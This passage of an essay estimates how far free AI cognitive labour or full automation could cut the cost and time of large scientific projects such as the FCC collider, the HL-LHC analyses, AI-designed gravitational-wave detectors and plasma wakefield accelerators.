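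The ELT is further along than its rivals. More than half of its main mirror has reached Chile (ESO, *More than half of the ELT’s giant mirror is now in Chile*). The American-led Thirty Meter Telescope still has no funded site. In September 2026 its partners failed to agree on whether to accept money from Spain to build it in the Canary Islands, according to the astronomy institute that runs the observatory there (IAC, 2026). An AI could have drafted the agreement in minutes, but the partners would still have had to consent to it.

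### What a collider would cost if thinking were free

CERN's cost estimate for FCC-ee excludes CERN staff. Arduini and colleagues expect construction to take about 15,000 staff-years at an average of CHF 210,000 each, which adds CHF 3.2 billion. They give no separate figure for FCC-ee's magnets, so the table also includes FCC-hh, the later proton collider. The staff cost for FCC-hh is a rough estimate, based on a rule in the same report that relates labour to the price of equipment.

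| Cost (CHF billion) | FCC-ee | FCC-hh, in the same tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling and other civil engineering | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Magnets | Included below | 10.0 |
| Accelerator, apart from FCC-hh's magnets | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Power, cooling and other infrastructure | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Detectors | 1.6 | Not yet estimated |
| Removing the old machine | – | 0.2 |
| Staff | 3.2 | About 5 |
| Total | 18.5 | About 24 |

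If all design, software and management became free, CERN would still need technicians to install equipment by hand, so not all of the CHF 3.2 billion for staff time would be saved. There would also be savings on contracts, because contractors' prices include the pay of engineers and managers. If cognitive labour makes up half of the staff time and a tenth of the contracts, the total saving would be CHF 3.1 billion. If it makes up all of the staff time and 30 percent of the contracts, the saving would be CHF 7.7 billion. Between 58 and 83 percent of the cost would remain. The shares of cognitive labour are assumptions, but the tunnel and equipment would still cost a great deal under any plausible ones.

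Better designs could save more money than getting the design work for free. Between 2019 and 2025, engineers shortened the planned ring from 97.75 to 90.65 km, reduced the number of surface sites from twelve to eight and more than halved the land needed. A way to make FCC-hh's magnets at half the price would save CHF 5 billion, which is as much as all of its staff cost. CERN's researchers already hope to make the superconductor much cheaper, partly by finding more manufacturers.

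In the thinking-only case, cost disease would make colliders more expensive to build. Suppose half of a collider's cost is physical labour, and national income and builders' pay both rise tenfold while the other costs stay the same. The collider would then cost 5.5 times as much, so the same share of national income would buy only 1.8 times as many colliders.

Cheap cognitive labour would also relieve a shortage of experts. Shiltsev estimated in 2014 that the world had at most 1,500 accelerator physicists and experienced engineers, and he warned that any multibillion-dollar project would need considerable time to assemble its team. AI could do much of these experts' work, but not that of the technicians who weld pipes and align magnets.

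### Thirty-four years from study to physics

Arduini and colleagues give a timeline for FCC-ee from the first design study in 2014 to the start of research in 2048. Many of the stages overlap, so the table assigns each year to the stage that mainly holds up the next one.

| Stage | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and feasibility studies | 2014–2024 | 11 |
| Approval and funding | 2025–2027 | 3 |
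| Permits, research on components and detailed design | 2028–2032 | 5 |
| Digging and fitting out the tunnel | 2033–2040 | 8 |
| Installing the accelerator | 2041–2045 | 5 |
| Final commissioning with beams | 2046–2047 | 2 |

If everything before the digging took no time, 15 of the 34 years would remain. For a new collider that nobody had studied, the largest time savings would come from the feasibility studies, which are mostly calculation, design and negotiation. Some of that work is physical, since geologists have to drill into the rock to examine it.

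The time needed for component research would shrink less. CERN allows five to six years to improve FCC-ee's cavities and power sources, and 15 years to get from short 14-tesla magnets to 15-metre ones for FCC-hh. Engineers have to wind each prototype magnet, bake it, cool it almost to absolute zero and test it. If a project needs six year-long rounds of this, better simulation might reduce them to three. Engineers still couldn't safely skip every test, because small movements in the coil can make a magnet suddenly lose its superconductivity.

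Planning can shorten even the excavation. CERN's *FCC Underground Civil Engineering Update* (2025) schedules the digging of the experiment caverns from the end of 2033 to 2038. Spraying concrete onto the walls where the tunnel widens, instead of casting it in place, saves up to 24 months. Planners also shortened the schedule by arranging for several jobs to run in parallel.

But finishing FCC-ee's design early would not bring research forward by as many years. The LHC is due to run until the end of 2041, and CERN does not have the money or staff to commission another large machine before then. Arduini and colleagues conclude that no new collider could start there before the mid-2040s, even if the technology were ready. Extra funding could relax that limit, though in the thinking-only case CERN would still have to find technicians. Funding matters even more for FCC-hh, which could start in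 2055 if it were built on its own as fast as technology allows, but would be delayed to 2074 if it were built after FCC-ee.

### What better planning could save

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun, adjusted for inflation, varies greatly between types of project.

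| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Overrun as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 1% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 38% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |

If FCC-ee's civil engineering went over budget by as much as the average tunnel, and its equipment by as much as the average aerospace project, the total would rise by CHF 7.8 billion, about as much as free cognitive labour would save under the more generous assumptions above. Preventing mistakes through good management might therefore save as much as eliminating salaries.

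However, a project can go over budget without wasting money if its budget was too low. If supporters promise a tunnel for 700 million francs when it can't be built for less than a billion, it will overrun by at least 300 million even with perfect management. Flyvbjerg blames many overruns on optimism and on deliberately low estimates that help a project win approval. AI could produce more accurate forecasts by comparing each proposal with similar past projects, but governments might then approve fewer proposals.

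The Webb telescope gives some idea of how much of an overrun is avoidable. In 2018 an independent review attributed about $600 million of extra cost and 18 months of delay to human errors, such as cleaning valves with the wrong solvent and fitting fasteners that came loose in a vibration test. An AI that watched every step might have caught these mistakes, but they account for only about an eighth of the cost increase since 2009. Much of the rest was spent developing and testing things nobody had built before, including a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court that had to unfold a million miles from Earth.

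Errors have also added to ITER's cost. Engineers found faulty welds and cracked cooling pipes in 2022 and had to lift out a section they had already installed. Better inspection could have found the faults sooner, but it cannot remove the costs that come from ITER's political structure. The partners wanted experience of making the difficult parts, so they divided the manufacturing between them. Companies in Europe and South Korea each make sections of the same vacuum vessel, and the sections must fit together to within millimetres.

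Flyvbjerg finds that projects made of many identical parts, such as solar farms, stay closest to their budgets because builders learn from each repetition. The ELT's mirror segments and FCC-hh's magnets have this advantage, but their caverns, domes and detectors do not. If better planning halved the typical overrun (the size of this reduction is a guess), it would save about 14 percent of a tunnel's final cost and 27 percent of a nuclear plant's. The savings for most large scientific instruments would probably fall between these figures.

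### How full automation would change the answer

If only cognitive labour were free, most of a collider's cost would remain because of the physical work involved, which robots could do. If labour makes up 60 percent of contractors' prices, the same as its share of US income, removing that labour and CERN's own staff costs would cut the cost of the FCC-ee collider from CHF 18.5 billion to about CHF 6 billion, excluding the cost of the robots.

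They could also do much more of the work in parallel. Eight tunnelling machines that each advanced 15 metres a day would dig 90.7 km in just over two years, and sixteen would need about one year. FCC-hh needs about 4,200 bending magnets if each is 15 metres long, and CERN allows 15 years to produce them. Ten times as many production lines could make them in a year and a half, not counting the time to build the lines. Sinking shafts, lining caverns, cooling thousands of tonnes of metal and tuning the beams would still take time. It seems possible to get from the start of digging to the first research in four or five years instead of 15, though nobody has worked out such a schedule in detail.

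Cheap digging would also change which design is best. In 2001 American physicists proposed a 40 TeV proton collider in a 233 km tunnel. Based on the formula for momentum, it would have needed magnets of only about 2 tesla, much weaker than the LHC's. With robots to dig and assemble the ring, a laboratory could choose simple magnets and a very long tunnel instead of waiting 15 or 25 years for stronger magnets. The Snowmass task force also considered a 500 TeV collider in the sea that would cost more than $80 billion. With 3-tesla magnets, its bending radius would be about 280 km.

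If an economy doubled every year, a collider that costs CHF 18.5 billion today would after ten years take the same share of output as one costing CHF 18 million does now. Governments would then have less reason to argue over the cost, although they would still have to agree on a site. They might also be tempted to delay construction, since waiting a year would halve the share of output it took and might allow a better design, but if they kept waiting they would never get any data.

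## When better analysis can replace a new instrument

While governments put off building a collider, physicists have to make do with the data they already have. Bayes' theorem gives a general test of Amodei's claim that they lack data rather than ingenuity:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | theory A) / P(data | theory B)

P(data | theory A) is the probability of getting the observed results if theory A is true. If theories A and B predict the same results for every measurement made so far, the ratio of P(data | theory A) to P(data | theory B) is 1, and better analysis of those measurements cannot change the odds. For example, suppose one theory adds a particle with a mass of 40 TeV to the known ones and another does not. The LHC's collisions reach only 13.6 TeV, so they cannot produce the particle, and the two theories predict almost identical results.

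Existing measurements can sometimes decide between theories without a new instrument, because nobody has worked out what every theory predicts for every measurement. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and he needed no new observation. More often, two theories predict slightly different results and noise hides the difference. Better analysis can then partly replace a bigger instrument.

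### More from the same collisions

The LHC produces pairs of Higgs bosons about a thousand times less often than single ones, and the rate depends on how strongly Higgs bosons interact with one another. About a third of the pairs decay into four bottom quarks, each of which produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Ordinary collisions also produce vast numbers of jets, so physicists have to find a small signal S in a large background B:

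significance ≈ S / √B

S and B both grow in proportion to the data, so significance grows only with the square root of the data. An analysis that doubles the significance therefore has the same effect as collecting four times as much data.

One way to reduce B is to get better at recognising jets from bottom quarks. A particle containing a bottom quark lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel a few millimetres, so some of the tracks in its jet start away from the collision point. Older software analysed the tracks with several hand-designed algorithms and combined the results. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) describes GN2, a neural network that works on the tracks directly. In real collisions, GN2 rejects charm-quark jets 3.5 times as well as the previous software while keeping the same share of bottom-quark jets. ATLAS, one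 of the LHC's two largest experiments, projects that GN2 will make some searches, including the one for Higgs pairs, up to 30 percent more sensitive. Its successor, GN3, rejects charm jets 1.8 times as well as GN2, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026).

Such gains have changed what physicists expect from the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), an upgrade that should collect about 20 times as much data as the LHC did between 2015 and 2018. *Higgs Physics at the HL-LHC and HE-LHC* (2019) forecast that the ATLAS and CMS experiments together would detect Higgs pairs with a significance of 4 standard deviations, short of the 5 that physicists require for a discovery. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025) forecasts more than 7 with the same amount of data. Without the improvement, reaching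 that significance would take three times as much data, or roughly 20 extra years of running. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) names deep-learning software for recognising bottom-quark jets as one of the stronger reasons for the improvement. Better selection of events also contributed.

CMS, the other large experiment, reanalysed its 2016–2018 collisions with newer methods in *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (2026). This lowered the expected limit on the rate of Higgs pairs by about 25 percent, equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data. With collisions from 2022 and 2023, the expected limit was more than twice as good for a given amount of data, equivalent to having over four times as much.

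Much of the difference comes from the collisions CMS discards. The detector cannot store every collision, so a system called the trigger selects which ones to keep within a fraction of a second. In the older data, it kept only 18 percent of the Higgs pairs that decayed into four bottom quarks, and no later analysis can recover the rest. For the newer data, CMS put a neural network into the trigger and kept 37 to 45 percent. Better software therefore helped much more in the trigger than in the analysis of stored data.

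A more sensitive analysis can also give a weaker result. The original analysis of the 2016–2018 data ruled out production of Higgs pairs at more than 3.9 times the predicted rate, while the new one rules out only rates above 10 times the prediction. Random fluctuations had made the first result look stronger than the experiment's sensitivity justified.

Yang and Li (2025), in *Potential of di-Higgs observation via a calibratable jet-free HH(4b) search framework*, calculate that larger neural networks, trained on individual particles instead of jets, could make this search more than five times as sensitive. By the square-root rule, that is equivalent to collecting at least 25 times as much data, and it might reveal Higgs pairs before the upgraded collider starts. Yang and Li checked the method by reproducing two earlier CMS results, but the fivefold gain is still a projection.

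| Improvement | Gain in sensitivity | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| CMS reanalysis of old collisions | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| HL-LHC forecast, 2019 to 2025 | 1.75 times | 3 times |
| CMS with the new trigger and analysis | More than 2 times | More than 4 times |
| Yang and Li's projection | More than 5 times | More than 25 times |

The amount of data limits these gains. The mathematicians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the most powerful test between two fully specified theories compares the probability of the data under each. Once software comes close to doing this, only more data will help. Even a perfect detector with no background cannot measure a rate from N random events with a relative uncertainty much below 1/√N, so 100 decays give about 10 percent and 10,000 give about 1 percent. The HL-LHC should measure how often the Higgs boson decays into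 two muons to within 7.1 percent with two-thirds of its planned data and 5.9 percent with all of it, which is close to the improvement the square-root rule predicts.

But in the same projections, theoretical calculations are the largest source of uncertainty for most of the Higgs boson's interactions. Those calculations are cognitive labour, and AI could improve them without any new apparatus. Amodei's point holds for the question of which theory of undiscovered heavy particles is correct, but much of what physicists want to learn from the LHC depends on calculations like these.

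### Predicting a measurement instead of making it

Biologists usually find a protein's shape by firing X-rays at crystals of it or by imaging frozen copies with an electron microscope, which can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, often in minutes. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as shapes found by experiment.

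DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over five decades and placed in a public archive. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, measuring them again would cost $17 billion, not far below the price of FCC-ee. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so the cost of replacing the archive comes to about $85 per prediction. Measuring all those proteins would have cost $20 trillion, although nobody would have paid to measure most of them.

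A similar method would work wherever scientists have measured many examples of the same kind of thing. It is less reliable for proteins that have few known relatives or that change shape as they work, and drug designers still measure the structures that matter most to them. Particle physicists have no data from collisions at 80 TeV. A neural network trained on the LHC's data could predict the results at that energy only by assuming that no new particles appear, which is the assumption a new collider would test.

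### Designing a better instrument

Amodei argues, against a common view, that AI could supply new data as well as analyse it, because it could invent new ways to measure things. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a measuring technique, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. Physicists have tested the idea on gravitational-wave detectors.

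LIGO, a pair of American detectors, sends laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and compares the beams that return. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' lengths by far less than the width of a proton. One laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beamsplitters can be arranged in 3,000 different layouts, and using ten mirrors or beamsplitters raises the number to more than 100 million. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that people have explored only about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

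Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, turned detector design into a computer search. They simulated a grid of beamsplitters surrounded by mirrors. Setting a mirror to let all the light through effectively removes it, so changing the settings could change the layout. Their program, Urania, started about 1,000 searches in parallel, kept the best designs and removed parts that made no difference. In 1.5 million hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $60,000 at four cents an hour, it found 50 designs better than Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO. They had optimised Voyager's settings first, so the improvement had to come from new layouts.

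The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star mergers is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space, so it should observe about 69 times as many events. For supernovae, the average gain in sensitivity is 1.6, which would mean almost four times as many events. Most of the designs would not need new kilometre-long tubes, so they could save a great deal of construction.

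All of these gains come from simulations. The main comparisons include noise from lasers and quantum effects, while Krenn and colleagues analyse the random motion of warm mirrors separately. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* (2025), a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing detectors after successful tests. Those tests would need real mirrors and lasers, so they would be slow in the thinking-only case.

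### Choosing experiments well

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. A person or an AI model proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it, so programming ability could not affect the comparison much. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

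The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The test had only eight problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

More thinking seemed to replace some experiments. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about 1.4 times as efficient when it had to reason for longer between experiments, although the uncertainty range includes no gain and the total cost rose 53 percent. It started writing down predictions before each run and listing the results that would make it stop early. Researchers also don't need to run an experiment if they can reliably predict its result. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions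 and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

The problems in the test suited AI, because each had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. Unlike the best human experts, the models rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was more than luck. None of 540 solutions that models submitted, and none of the human solutions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Nobody has a comparable figure for a biology laboratory or a telescope, where results are slower and noisier, so 2.3 is a very rough guide to what AI could save there.

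### Plasma wakefield acceleration

A new way to accelerate particles could give physicists data at higher energies without an enormous tunnel. In an ordinary accelerator, particles gain energy from radio waves inside metal cavities. If the field is too strong, sparks damage a copper cavity, and a superconducting one stops superconducting. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have already separated into electrons and ions, so it can carry a much stronger field.

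A short, dense bunch of electrons, or a laser pulse, shoots through the plasma and pushes the light plasma electrons aside. The heavy ions hardly move, which leaves a bubble of positive charge behind the bunch. A second bunch of electrons, following in the right part of the bubble, gains energy from the electric field there. The strongest field that a simple plasma wave can carry is approximately

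field (volts per metre) = 96 × √n

where n is the number of plasma electrons per cubic centimetre. At 2.7 × 10¹⁷ this gives 50 billion volts per metre. Ian Blumenfeld and colleagues reached about that field in 2007 at the SLAC laboratory in California, where they doubled the energy of some 42 GeV electrons in 85 centimetres of plasma. The laboratory's ordinary accelerator had needed 3 kilometres to bring them to 42 GeV.

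Many physicists would like an electron collider with a total energy of 10 TeV, or 5 TeV per beam. A proton's energy is shared among its quarks and gluons, so reaching 10 TeV in a collision between two of these particles would take proton collisions at about 100 TeV, more than FCC-hh would provide.

| Method | Field (million volts per metre) | Accelerating length for 5 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting cavities, as planned for the International Linear Collider | 31.5 | 159 km |
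| Copper cavities designed at CERN | 100 | 50 km |
| Plasma at a moderate field | 1,000 | 5 km |
| Plasma at the field reached in 2007 | 50,000 | 100 m |

These lengths exclude the gaps between accelerating sections and the equipment that focuses the beams. *Plasma wakefield* (2025) suggests that plasma could shorten a 1 TeV collider from tens of kilometres to a few hundred metres. *Searches for electroweak singlets at future plasma wakefield colliders* (2026) says more cautiously that a 10 TeV machine could in principle fit on a site the size of the one for the International Linear Collider, which would reach less than a tenth of that energy.

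A single bunch of driving electrons doesn't carry enough energy to bring another bunch to 5 TeV, so the collider would need many plasma sections in a row, or 500 if each added 10 GeV. Losing 1 percent of the main beam's electrons at each section would leave fewer than 1 percent at the end, whereas losing 0.1 percent would leave about 60 percent. Between sections, magnets have to bring in a fresh driving bunch and refocus the main beam. The main design problems listed in *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) include the energy that electrons radiate in these gaps and the spreading of the beam.

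Positrons are even harder to accelerate this way, because the positive ions in the bubble, which pull electrons towards the centre, push positrons outwards. Physicists have accelerated positrons in plasma, but they have neither an efficient scheme suited to a collider nor a sufficiently intense source of positrons. Colliding electrons with electrons, or beams of high-energy light with each other, would avoid the problem, but *Design Initiative for a 10 TeV pCM Wakefield Collider* (2025) warns that these options might not let physicists study all the questions they want to.

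A shorter collider would not necessarily use less electricity. A beam's power depends on how many particles it delivers each second and on their energy, not on the length of the accelerator. Creating heavier particles also takes more collisions, because the chance of producing them in any one collision falls roughly as the inverse square of the energy.

An international design study now aims to produce a complete plan, with a cost estimate, for a 10 TeV machine. *A Linear Collider Vision for the Future of Particle Physics* (2025) treats the plasma version as a possible later upgrade to an ordinary linear collider. Cheap cognitive labour should help with the design, since a program like Urania could search through arrangements of plasma sections. But laboratories would still have to show with real beams that many sections work together, and nobody yet knows whether plasma can accelerate positrons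 efficiently.

### Experiments that run at nature's pace

Some experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so growing a billion from one cell takes 30 doublings, or about a month. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes need ten hours. Using more dishes would produce more cells, but it wouldn't shorten the time one cell takes to grow into a billion.

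Rare particle decays look like a similar problem but behave differently. If the average lifetime of a particle is τ, then

expected decays = number of particles × time / τ

as long as the time is much shorter than τ. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, and the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan watches about 7.5 × 10³³ of them in a tank of water. If protons live for 10³⁵ years on average, it should see at most one decay every 13 years. A tank ten times as large would see one every 16 months, because ten times the water is as good as ten times the wait. Under full automation, cheap construction could therefore shorten this kind of search, while better analysis could only make sure that physicists missed fewer of the decays.

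Studies of ageing are harder to speed up. A mouse lives for two or three years, so testing whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about that long, and a similar test in people could take decades. Researchers could save time by measuring something in the blood that predicts lifespan, but first they need evidence that it still predicts lifespan in people who take the drug. Blood samples from trials that began decades ago might supply some of that evidence, if researchers kept them.

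A series of experiments also takes longer when each depends on the result of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger computing cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning. If a project needs eight rounds of three months each, a thousand laboratories in parallel might reduce the number of rounds, but each round would still take three months.

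The effect on a whole project follows from a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If analysis takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of analysis and two years of growing cells, with no overlap. Making the analysis ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and making it a hundred times as fast makes the project 4.8 times as fast. Even if analysis took no time, the cells would still need two years, so the project could run at most five times as fast.

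The possible speedup depends on the share of calendar time that can be cut, not the share of people's effort. If researchers had analysed earlier batches while later ones grew, the same work could have taken eight years, and instantaneous analysis would then speed it up only fourfold. Digging, installation and commissioning take 15 of the 34 years for FCC-ee, so the speedup there is limited to about 2.3 times.

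Better thinking can also shorten the slow part of a project by reducing the number of rounds of experiments. If the two years of cell growth consist of eight three-month rounds, and an AI chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as in TasteVal, four rounds would be enough. With instantaneous analysis, the original ten-year project would then take one year instead of two.

Amodei guesses that major biological discoveries could come ten times as often. He argues that most of them do not depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once. A field that ran ten times as many projects would, after an initial wait, make discoveries ten times as often, even if each project took as long as before. In the thinking-only case, the field would need many more people to feed the cells and look after the animals. Under full automation, robots could staff as many laboratories as the economy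 could build, but a trial that follows patients for ten years would still take ten years to report.
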